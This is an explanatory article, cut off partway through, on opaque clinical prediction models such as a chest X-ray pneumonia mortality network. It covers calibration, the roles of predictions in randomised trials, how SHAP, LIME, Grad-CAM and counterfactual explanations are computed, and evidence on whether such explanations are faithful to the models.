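# Opaque clinical models: explanation, expert oversight, hybrid models and use in trials

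## What makes a clinical model opaque, and what it can do in a trial

A clinical prediction model uses data about a patient, such as age, blood results or an X-ray, to estimate the chance that the patient has a disease, will die within a month, or will respond to a drug. Some of these models fit on a printed card. Others contain millions of numbers that a computer adjusted using past cases, and not even the engineers who built them can follow how a patient's data lead to an estimate. A model is called opaque, or more commonly a black box, when people cannot follow how it reaches its estimates.

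Opaque models sometimes predict better than the printed card, which gives hospitals and drug companies a reason to use them anyway. But it is hard for doctors treating patients to know when to rely on them. The same problem arises in clinical trials, where the conclusion about a new drug may rest partly on predictions that nobody can trace.

### Sources of opacity

Doctors often use a score called CURB-65 to assess patients with pneumonia caught outside hospital. It gives one point for each of five findings: confusion, blood urea above 7 mmol/l, a breathing rate of 30 a minute or more, low blood pressure (systolic below 90 or diastolic 60 or less), and age 65 or over. Its developers studied 1,068 patients in Britain, New Zealand and the Netherlands. Fewer than 2% of patients with a score of 0 or 1 died within 30 days, against about 9% of those with a score of 2 and more than 19% of those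 with higher scores. Anyone can recompute the score in under a minute and see what it leaves out. The developers found that a low level of albumin, a blood protein, also predicted death, but they dropped it because many hospitals could not get the test out of hours. A doctor who has an albumin result knows that the score doesn't include it and can allow for that.

*AI predicts mortality risk in pneumonia patients* (Morton, 2023) describes a different kind of model for the same task. A team led by Eui Jin Hwang at Seoul National University College of Medicine trained a deep neural network on chest X-rays from 7,105 patients. The network passes each image through many layers of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts the numbers in each layer until the outputs come close to the recorded outcomes. For one patient, a 78-year-old woman with a CURB-65 score of 2, the network put the risk of dying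 within 30 days at 42%. She died 11 days after diagnosis. Her CURB-65 score is the sum of one point for her age and one for another of the five findings, but the 42% cannot be broken down in this way. The team produced a coloured map showing that the diseased right lung influenced the prediction most, but acknowledged that such maps do not explain the logic behind the prediction.

These networks are opaque partly because of their size. *C²A* (2026), a paper on reading chest X-rays, compares five networks built on the DenseNet-121 design. Each has between 8.5 and 11.9 million adjustable numbers and performs about six billion arithmetic operations on a single image. A person doing one operation a second would need about 190 years to check one prediction. Even then the result would be hard to use, because the intermediate steps do not correspond to clinical findings such as confusion or urea.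 In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), Cinà, Röber and colleagues point out that a single pixel means nothing on its own. When a map meant to explain a prediction highlights a region where a doctor sees a kidney, nobody knows whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else there.

Models that don't use images can be opaque in the same way. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, give the example of the Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial product that forecasts drops in blood pressure from the shape of the pressure wave in an artery. Its developers selected the inputs from millions of candidate variables, and its output has no straightforward physiological explanation.

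Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, give three reasons why people may be unable to follow a model: the model is complex, its owner conceals it, or the user lacks technical knowledge. Secrecy can make even a trivial model opaque. If a company sold CURB-65 as a sealed app and never published the five items, the app would be a black box to doctors even though it only does simple addition. Whether a model is opaque also depends on the user's training. A statistician can easily follow a regression equation that may mean little to the patient whose risk it gives. For this reason, Hatherley and colleagues quote the philosopher Carlos Zednik's suggestion that there are many black box problems, one for each group of people with a stake in the system.

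The three sources of opacity are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. Publication ends secrecy, and teaching helps a reader who lacks the background, but neither does much about complexity. A hospital could obtain all of a network's millions of numbers and hire the best engineers available, and still be unable to explain why the woman's risk came out at 42% rather than 15%.

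A transparent model avoids the problem because a person can read and check its full calculation. Examples are CURB-65, a short list of rules, and a sum of curves that the developers have plotted for inspection. Papers also call such models interpretable or white-box, and the vocabulary is not settled. Some researchers argue that developers should prefer transparent models from the start. The literature offers three main remedies for those who want to keep an opaque model. A post hoc explanation is an account of a prediction that a separate method, or the model itself, produces after training, such as the coloured map of the right lung. With a human in the loop, a person labels data, corrects the model or reviews its outputs before they take effect. A hybrid model divides prediction between a transparent part and an opaque part. For instance, it might use a simple score for the clear cases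 and a network for the rest.

### Accuracy, calibration, understanding and benefit

Disputes over opaque models often treat four separate questions as one: whether the model is accurate, whether it is calibrated, whether anyone understands it, and whether using it helps patients. The pneumonia network shows why a good answer to one question is weak evidence about the others.

Studies usually report accuracy as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Hwang's team tested the network on 467 and 381 patients from two other hospitals, and its AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.80. The network also raised fewer false alarms than CURB-65, correctly classing 61% to 69% of survivors as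 low-risk, compared with 44% to 58% for CURB-65.

The AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. Halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged, though a patient with a risk of 20% would now be told 10%. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, so about 20% of the patients to whom a model gives a 20% risk should have the event. The same network did worse on this measure. Zhu, Bak and Gao (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia*, a review of the field, report that its plots showed poor calibration at the outside hospitals. A common cause of poor calibration is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The difference between ranking and calibration matters in interpreting the case of the 78-year-old woman. Her death does not establish that the network's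 estimate was right, because people with a 9% risk die too. Distinguishing a 9% risk from a 42% risk requires the frequency of death among many similar patients.

How much calibration matters depends on the decision. A ward choosing the sickest patient for its one free intensive-care bed needs only a good ranking, but a doctor who wants to send home everyone with a risk below 2% needs the percentages to be right. Of the 19 outcome-prediction studies that Zhu and colleagues tabulate, 12 give no information on calibration, so their developers may not have checked it.

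Understanding a model is also separate from knowing how accurate it is. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large hospital database, with no prior selection of the variables. A closer look at how it worked showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. This is a sensible basis for prediction as long as staff keep calling priests to the dying. If the custom changed, or if the model moved to a hospital with different habits, its estimates could be badly wrong. The accuracy figures did not reveal this risk because the association held in the available data. But understanding a model does not make it accurate. CURB-65 is about as easy to understand as a model can be, and it raised more false alarms than the network did.

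Whether patients do better is the hardest of the four questions to answer. Hatherley and colleagues stress that a model improves health only through what people do with it, and that insurers' payment decisions, court rulings on liability and doctors' habits all affect whether a prediction leads to a recovery. Doctors may ignore a tool they distrust. In a survey of intensive-care staff that Abgrall and colleagues cite, 71% were unsure or disagreed that AI can be used reliably in their decisions. For pneumonia models the evidence is thin, since Zhu and colleagues found that the great majority of studies used old records and very few followed patients forward.

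The philosopher Alex John London argues that clinical models should be judged on proof that they work, even if no one understands how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they prescribed lithium for mood disorders without knowing how that worked. London says a general preference for simpler but less accurate models would be a "lethal prejudice". Cinà and colleagues reply that there is no need to choose between testing and explanation. They argue that rigorous testing should be the default for any clinical model, and that whether a model also needs to be explained depends on the task. Software that speeds up the reconstruction of scans may need no explanation, while a tool that predicts complications may need one if doctors are to weigh the reasons behind a risk.

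As with drugs, people can prove that a model helps without understanding why. But proof that a model helped in one hospital carries over to others less easily than proof about a drug. Aspirin is the same compound everywhere, whereas the pneumonia network's percentages became unreliable in new hospitals.

### Randomised trials and the roles of a prediction

The standard way to find out whether a treatment helps is a randomised controlled trial. Suppose 1,000 patients with pneumonia agree to test a new drug. A computer randomly assigns each of them to the drug or to a placebo, an inactive copy. Random assignment makes the two groups similar, on average, in age, severity of illness and even factors that nobody measured. If the trial then treats and assesses both groups alike, any later difference between them must come from either the drug or chance. Blinding helps keep care and assessment the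 same for both groups, because when neither patients nor staff know who receives what, their hopes cannot influence the care or the recording of results.

Before the trial starts, the investigators name the endpoint, the outcome by which they will judge the treatment, such as death within 30 days. If 55 of the 500 patients on placebo die (11%) and 40 of the 500 on the drug die (8%), the estimated effect is a reduction of 3 percentage points. This is only an estimate, because a different random assignment would have produced slightly different groups. With numbers like these, roughly one trial in ten would show a gap of 3 points or more, in either direction, even if the drug had no effect.

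A type I error is concluding that a treatment works when it does not. Trials conventionally limit the risk of making this error by chance to 5%, so the imaginary drug would not pass, though it may well work. The investigators could enrol more patients or find an analysis that removes some of the chance variation, for instance by adjusting for how ill each patient was at the outset. A flaw in the design or the measurements can also bias the estimate in one direction, and a larger trial would make the estimate more precise without removing that bias.

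A model's predictions can enter such a trial in six ways:

- They can choose the participants. The network reads each X-ray on admission, and the trial enrols only patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds some threshold.
- They can adjust the analysis. Each participant receives a prognostic score, a prediction from data collected before treatment of how that person would fare without the new drug, and the statisticians use it when they compare the groups.
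- They can replace controls. Predicted outcomes stand in for some or all of the patients who would otherwise have received the placebo.
- They can measure the endpoint. If the trial judges the drug by whether the lungs have cleared after a week, a model may read the follow-up X-rays in place of a radiologist.
- They can direct a participant's care during the trial, for example by deciding who gets a higher dose or who moves to intensive care.
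- They can be the intervention under test. Chance then decides which doctors or patients have the model's help, and the trial compares how the patients in the two groups fare.

The same network could fill several of these roles, and a mistake that is harmless in one might be serious in another. A predicted risk of 42% that should have been 15% could admit the wrong person to a trial, make a comparison between groups less precise, add a false death to a simulated control group, or send someone to intensive care unnecessarily. The safety of an opaque model in trials is therefore best assessed separately for each role, by considering what an error would lead to and whether anyone would notice it. Regulators consider a related concern, which they call model risk.

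Opacity most directly affects the second part. A doctor who reads the five items of CURB-65 may spot a bad rule before the first patient enrols. Nobody can inspect a deep network that way, so investigators have to find its errors mainly by comparing its predictions with outcomes that people have observed themselves. How far a trial allows that comparison depends on how it uses the prediction.

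## How explanations are computed after a prediction

Post hoc explanation software runs a finished model on chosen inputs, without changing it, and turns the results into something a doctor can read, such as a list of findings, each with a score, or a coloured patch on an X-ray. Some methods only need to run the model, so they work even on a product whose maker keeps its contents secret. Others need access to the network's internal numbers.

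Explanations also differ in scope. Cinà and colleagues separate local methods, which explain the prediction for one patient, from global methods, which describe how a model behaves over many patients. A doctor treating a patient mostly needs a local explanation, while a hospital deciding whether to adopt a model also needs a global one.

### Shapley values

Suppose a model uses a pneumonia patient's age and blood lactate, which rises when tissues run short of oxygen, to predict her risk of death. The average predicted risk across all patients is 10%, and hers is 40%. Her doctor wants to know how much of the 30-point difference comes from each input.

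One approach is to give the model one input at a time and watch the risk move. With her age alone the risk is 20%, and with her lactate alone it is 16%. But the points that each input adds depend on which one the model receives first:

| Order | Age adds | Lactate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then lactate | 10 points (10% to 20%) | 20 points (20% to 40%) |
| Lactate, then age | 24 points (16% to 40%) | 6 points (10% to 16%) |
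| Average | 17 points | 13 points |

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved the equivalent problem of dividing a team's winnings among its players. He averaged each player's contribution over every order in which the team could assemble. By this method, age receives (10 + 24)/2 = 17 points and lactate receives (6 + 20)/2 = 13, which add up to the full 30.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used method SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this idea. For a model with n inputs, the contribution of input i is:

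φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the risk the model predicts when it has only those inputs. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket is the change in predicted risk when input i is added to S. With two inputs, both shares are one half, which gives the averages in the table.

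Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way to give each input a single number that satisfies three properties: the numbers add up to the prediction, an absent input gets zero, and an input's number never falls if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before with every combination of the other inputs. This is a strong argument for Shapley values over other ways of dividing credit among the inputs, but it applies only once someone has defined v(S).

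The amount of computation grows quickly because n inputs form 2ⁿ sets. Twenty inputs form more than a million sets, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider exact calculation generally infeasible with more than 20 inputs. A version called KernelSHAP runs the model on a sample of the sets and estimates the contributions by regression. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to calculate exact values quickly.

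The doctor typically sees a chart that starts at the average risk of 10% and climbs to 40%, with one bar for each input. Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025), in *From Explainability to Action*, doubt that this chart is useful in a 15-minute psychiatric consultation, where it gives the clinician more data to interpret. They describe a system that predicts suicide risk from clinical notes and passes the SHAP results to a language model, which rewrites them as a clinical narrative. The narrative may be easier to read, but it adds no information about the risk model, and the language model can introduce errors.

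The 17 and 13 points also do not show how much of the risk comes from an interaction between the two inputs. If the inputs acted separately, the patient's risk would be 10 + 10 + 6 = 26%. The other 14 points appear only when old age and high lactate occur together, and the Shapley calculation gives half of them to each input. A different model, in which age alone gives a risk of 27%, lactate alone gives 23%, and both give 40%, has no interaction but produces the same Shapley values. A doctor who sees only the two bars cannot tell which model produced them, even though, if the patient's lactate were unknown, the first model would put her risk at 20% and the second at 27%.

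Interaction indices give pairs of inputs their own share. In this example, one such index would assign 10 points to age, 6 to lactate and 14 to the pair. But the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of inputs, and a model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs.

### Baselines and missing inputs

Every contribution is relative to a baseline. The patient's risk is 30 points higher than an average patient's, but her doctor may be more interested in why it is higher than that of other people her age, whose average risk is 20%. Relative to people her age, age contributes nothing and lactate contributes all 20 points, whereas lactate was the smaller contribution relative to the average patient, even though the model, the patient and the prediction are the same.

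Sarpong and Commey give a simple mathematical example of this effect. Their model multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets half of the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second input gets all of it. They stress that both answers are correct, each for its own baseline. If a chart doesn't state its baseline, the doctor has to guess which comparison it shows.

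A less visible choice is how to fill in the inputs that the explanation method treats as missing. Most models cannot run with a blank in place of lactate, for example, so the software substitutes values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions. Those values can come from all patients (the marginal approach) or only from patients who resemble this one in the known inputs (the conditional approach). The two approaches give the same result when the inputs are independent of each other, but clinical measurements rarely are.

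*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows with a small example how much this can matter. In a clinical version of the example, a model outputs 100% when lactate is high and 0% when it is not. The model also receives the patient's blood pressure but does not use it. Half of the patients in the records have both high lactate and low blood pressure, and the other half have neither. The average output is therefore 50%, and the output for a patient with both findings is 50 points higher.

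Under the marginal approach, lactate receives all 50 points and blood pressure receives none. Under the conditional approach, low blood pressure implies high lactate, so the average prediction rises to 100% once blood pressure is known, and each input receives 25 points. A doctor would wrongly conclude from the second chart that the model relies on blood pressure.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal approach is the right one for explaining a model. But it mixes values from different people, which can produce impossible patients, such as one with a systolic pressure of 85 and a diastolic pressure of 95. The model was not trained on such patients, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary. A SHAP chart may use either the marginal or the conditional approach. Lundberg and Lee defined their values conditionally but suggested approximating them by assuming that inputs are independent,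 and TreeSHAP offers a version of each. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) also describes a causal version, which requires a diagram of how the inputs influence one another.

Correlated inputs cause another problem, whichever method is used to fill gaps. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Multicollinearity* (2024) warns that when two inputs carry nearly the same information, SHAP may give only one of them a high score. That score may correctly describe a model that relies on one of the two inputs but be a poor guide to the disease, since another model might rely on the other input. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) reports that in a case study of heart attack patients, the results of SHAP and another method, LIME, depended heavily on the choice of model and on correlations among the inputs.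 A hospital that replaces one accurate model with another may therefore see different explanations for the same patient's risk.

### Local surrogate models

A curve looks almost straight if one examines a short enough piece of it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this fact in LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which replaces the opaque model with a simple one that only has to be right near a single patient. The software works in four steps:

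1. It makes many altered copies of the patient's record, each with some of the findings changed or removed.
2. It runs the opaque model on every copy and records the predicted risk.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the patient.
4. It fits a weighted sum of a few findings to the recorded risks, so that the sum is most accurate for the copies with the largest weights.

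The coefficients of this sum are the explanation. In an illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction, while the absence of fatigue counted against it.

The weight in step 3 is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the patient. The number σ sets the width of the neighbourhood, and the doctor does not normally see it. Suppose LIME uses four records from the earlier example, with risks of 40% for the patient's own values, 20% without her lactate, 16% without her age and 10% without either. In a wide neighbourhood, all four records count about equally, and the best fit gives 17 points to age and 13 to lactate, as the Shapley calculation did. In a very narrow neighbourhood, the record with neither value hardly counts, and the best fit approaches 24 points for age and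 20 for lactate.

The narrow answer correctly describes the effect of removing one input while keeping the other. But its two numbers add up to 44 points, although the patient's risk is only 30 points above average. Using the same sum to calculate an average patient's risk would give −4%. Lundberg and Lee found a weighting that makes this kind of regression reproduce the Shapley values for any number of inputs. LIME's usual weights do not reproduce them, so its coefficients may not add up to the prediction.

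The software usually picks the altered copies at random, so a second run can give somewhat different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in this process. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model curves sharply even close to the patient, there may be no weighted sum that describes it well. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits the model's outputs and showing this to the user. Without that figure, a doctor can't tell from a LIME chart whether the simple model is a good copy of the opaque one, even for this patient.

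### Heat maps for images

Contributions from single pixels would mean little to a radiologist, so methods for images produce a map instead. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced one of the simplest, the saliency map. It is based on how much the network's score for a diagnosis would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. This quantity is the gradient of the score, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. The map shows the size of the gradient but not its sign, so a pixel that is bright on the map has a strong effect on the score, which may be up or down.

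The score's sensitivity to a small change in part of an image is different from how much that part already contributes to the score. If a dense white area in a lung has already raised the score as far as it can, making the area slightly whiter has no effect, and it may be dark on the map.

Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, or Grad-CAM, works at a later stage of the network. In the networks that usually read images, each layer produces a set of small grids called feature maps, which record where in the image certain patterns occur. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last layer that still keeps track of position. For each feature map Aᵏ, the software averages the gradient of the diagnosis score y over all the cells of the map. The average, αₖ, measures how strongly that pattern pushes the score up or down. The software then combines the maps:

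Heat map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ )

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which the software stretches over the image and colours. If the image is 224 pixels wide and high, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. The smooth red patch the doctor sees looks more precise than the calculation behind it and cannot outline a small nodule.

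The ReLU step also limits the map to evidence for the diagnosis. On a chest X-ray, a clear left lung might have lowered the predicted risk considerably without leaving any colour. Selvaraju and colleagues included the step because without it the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target object. Their maps separated objects better than the older gradient methods did. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, an older method produced almost the same picture for "cat" as for "dog", while Grad-CAM highlighted only the named animal.

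Occlusion, a slower alternative, covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. It is easier to understand, but someone must choose whether to fill the patch with grey, black or a blurred copy, which raises the problem of missing inputs again.

None of these maps shows what the network recognised in the highlighted area. Cinà and colleagues note that explanations based on health records are better in this respect. If the software singles out a patient's glucose and body mass index, a doctor knows what those inputs are and can consider whether relying on them makes sense.

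### Counterfactuals and similar cases

Another way to explain a prediction is to describe a change that would have altered it. A counterfactual explanation might state that the patient's predicted risk would fall below 10% if her lactate were 1.2 and her breathing rate 18. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such statements mainly for people who face automated decisions, for example about a loan. The software searches for an altered record x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

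λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's prediction for the altered record, y′ is the target, and d is the distance from the real record x. The software raises λ until the prediction is close enough to the target.

Wachter and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations on a network that estimated the risk of diabetes in women of Pima heritage from eight inputs. They looked for changes to each woman's inputs that would bring her score to 0.5. One woman would have a score of 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into the glucose tolerance test were 154.3. For another woman, both glucose and insulin had to change.

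The change that the software proposes depends largely on how distance is measured. In a second experiment, Wachter and colleagues used a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. For a white student with an average grade of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, the software searched for a change that would lower the predicted result to the average. It returned an impossible grade of −1.6 when the distance counted one grade point the same as one exam point and race was restricted to its two recorded values. When the researchers divided each change by the typical spread of that input, the software left the grade unchanged and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

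A counterfactual may be useless to a patient if it calls for a change they cannot make, such as becoming 20 years younger. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore developed DiCE, which offers several counterfactuals and aims for changes that are feasible for the person. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes the method as penalising similarity between counterfactuals while keeping them close to the original record. Offering several is also less misleading, because a single counterfactual shows only one of the routes to a different prediction. Wachter and colleagues point out that if a counterfactual leaves an input unchanged, this is not evidence that the input was irrelevant.

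Doctors often reason from patients they remember, and case-based explanation imitates this. The software represents each patient as a list of numbers, which may be the original measurements or values from inside the network. It then finds the past patients whose numbers are closest to the new patient's and shows their records and outcomes. Kandala and colleagues consider the approach highly intuitive for clinicians. They describe ProtoDep, which explains a person's predicted risk of depression by comparing their social media profile with representative examples of depressive behaviour.

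Explanations that show similar past patients depend, as counterfactuals do, on how distance is measured. Two X-rays may be neighbours because both show pneumonia in the right lung, or because they came from the same machine. The outcomes of the retrieved patients are also easy to overinterpret. Two deaths among five similar patients match a predicted risk of 40%, but would not be surprising if the true risk were 20%. The display also doesn't establish that the model used those five patients to reach its prediction, because the software chose them afterwards unless the model itself works by comparing cases.

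### Summaries of a whole model

A common way to summarise a model is to average the absolute SHAP values for each input across many patients. The resulting ranking can hide inputs that matter greatly to a few patients, which makes it a bad explanation of those patients' predictions. For example, an input that adds 30 points to the risk of one patient in 100 and nothing for the rest has an average of 0.3 points, so it ranks below an input that moves everyone's risk by 1 point.

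The ranking also does not show whether an input improves the predictions. If a model relies heavily on a measurement that is pure noise, that measurement will still have large SHAP values. SAGE, a related method that Sarpong and Commey describe, divides the model's predictive performance, rather than its output, among the inputs. A useless measurement therefore gets little or no credit, however much it changes the predictions.

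Ribeiro and colleagues select a small set of patients whose explanations together cover the model's most important inputs. A person who reads these explanations may notice faults that accuracy figures miss. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number was strongly associated with the diagnosis. A model that relied on this number would do well in testing and fail on new patients, but the number would appear in its explanations, where a reader could see that it did not belong. Whether an explanation can be trusted to reveal such a fault depends on how faithfully it represents the model, which researchers have to test separately.

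### Contribution and causation

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a patient's real characteristics from the numbers that someone types into the computer. The typed numbers cause the model's output, and a Shapley value describes that relationship. Calculating it requires no knowledge of what causes the patient's illness.

One intensive-care model linked a priest's visit with imminent death. SHAP would give the visit a large positive contribution to the predicted risk, and a counterfactual search might show that the risk would be much lower without it. Both statements would be true of the model, but keeping priests away would not help patients live longer.

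A counterfactual explanation is easier to mistake for a claim about treatment when the input is something that doctors treat. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for predicting heart disease and gives this counterfactual as an example of actionable output: "Reducing chol by 40 mg/dL would reduce predicted risk". This describes how the model's output changes when someone enters a lower cholesterol value and leaves the rest of the record unchanged. A real patient could lower her cholesterol by taking a drug, losing weight or falling seriously ill, and each of these would affect her heart differently. Trials provide good evidence that some cholesterol-lowering drugs prevent heart attacks, but the model's explanation adds nothing to that evidence.

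Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method changes inputs as though they were independent. It uses no causal model, partly because accurate ones are hard to build. They accept that a doctor choosing a treatment might need counterfactuals from a causal model. Cinà and colleagues hold that explanations are generally not evidence of treatment effects and have a causal meaning only if the underlying model is causal.

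In drug research, interpreting an explanation as causal could make a helpful drug look harmful. Suppose doctors give an antibiotic mainly to their sickest pneumonia patients. A model trained on the hospital's records may then predict a higher risk for anyone who received the drug, and SHAP will correctly show that the drug raised the predicted risk. A reader who took this for the drug's effect would conclude that it endangers patients, although it may be saving some of them. A randomised trial of the antibiotic would avoid this error.

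## Whether explanations match what the model does

An explanation can look right to a doctor without being faithful to the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. It is hard to measure because nobody has a correct explanation of an opaque model to compare against, so researchers have devised indirect tests. Most of these can show that an explanation is wrong but not that it is right.

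### Maps of untrained networks

If a saliency map describes what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the adjustable numbers in trained networks with random ones, layer by layer, from the output back towards the image. After each step, they redrew the map and measured how closely it resembled the original.

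Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized. But guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. The maps from these two methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained network. On a chest X-ray, such a map might trace the ribs and the border of the heart whatever the network had learned.

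In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. If a method produces similar maps for these networks and for properly trained ones, its maps cannot explain how the images relate to the diagnoses.

The tests also showed that people are poor judges of maps. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. By then, the map's positive and negative values no longer correlated with those in the original map. The outline survived because the method multiplies the gradients by the image.

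Later work qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. This suggests that the original verdict depended partly on the choice of images. Researchers still use the test on new designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising the parameters of a new type of image network changed its maps considerably, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion goes further than the test allows, because a program that converted the parameters into random speckle would also produce a new map whenever they changed, even though its maps would explain nothing.

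### Comparisons with radiologists

With medical images, researchers can also check whether a map points to where a radiologist sees disease. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) did this for seven methods and ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs, in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide a reference. Three others drew their own outlines so that the researchers could compare the maps with human performance. The researchers measured overlap, which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, and hit rate, which is how often the point the map marked as most important fell inside the reference outline.

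Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods, but its overlap was on average 26.6% worse than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. For lung lesions its overlap was 76.2% worse, as one would expect, since its coarse grid cannot outline a small nodule. But for consolidation, in which fluid or pus fills the air spaces, its overlap was 56.1% better than the radiologists'.

The most puzzling result was for tubes, pacemakers and other support devices. The network detected them with an AUROC of 0.969, but when it correctly detected a device, Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily tell whether the map or the network was at fault. Grad-CAM may have missed the area that mattered, or the network may have recognised these patients by other signs, such as the way bedridden patients lie. Agreement with radiologists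 is therefore an imperfect measure of faithfulness, because if a network relies on an arrow in the corner of an X-ray, a faithful map will highlight the arrow and score zero.

Another test, which doesn't need radiologists, shows the network only the parts of an image that a map ranks highest and records how strongly the network still predicts the diagnosis. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports such a test on chest X-rays. A version of Integrated Gradients scored 0.735, but Grad-CAM scored 0.594, which was lower than the 0.683 from revealing parts of the image at random. The researchers advise caution about the measure because it gave low ranks to methods whose maps looked more focused to them. But Adebayo and colleagues found it misleading to judge maps by how convincing they look. A better reason for caution is that a network trained on whole X-rays may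 respond unpredictably to fragments.

*Beyond Explainability*, a March 2026 student essay by Hackstadt, cites a 2025 meta-analysis that found low faithfulness scores for explanations of medical images and inconsistent results when the images contained noise.

### Disagreement between methods

Researchers have no radiologist's outline to compare explanations against when a model uses blood results or other tabular data, but they can check whether two explanation methods agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

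Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. Their simplest measure, feature agreement, is the share of the top inputs that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared inputs that have the same position in both lists. Suppose one explanation of a pneumonia patient's risk lists lactate, age and urea, and another lists age, lactate and albumin. Feature agreement is then two thirds and rank agreement is zero.

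For the news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement was higher for the criminal defendants, but those records had only seven inputs and the researchers compared the top five. Two lists of five chosen at random from seven inputs would share 71% of their entries on average. For photographs, agreement depended heavily on whether the methods scored patches of the image or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image, scored pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001.

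Some disagreement is legitimate because the methods measure different things. In the earlier example of the patient with a 40% risk, LIME gave age 24 points when its neighbourhood was very narrow, while the Shapley calculation gave it 17, and both numbers correctly described the same model. But a doctor looking at two charts can't easily tell what each one measures. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

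*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This would spare users some confusion, and if the training also makes the model simpler, the methods may agree because their explanations are accurate. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so agreement is weak evidence that either one matches what the model does.

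### An impossibility result

A doctor who reads that lactate added 30 points to a patient's predicted risk will probably assume that a slightly lower lactate would give a lower prediction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference is unreliable.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction at the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, each input receives the contribution that its own curve would give it.

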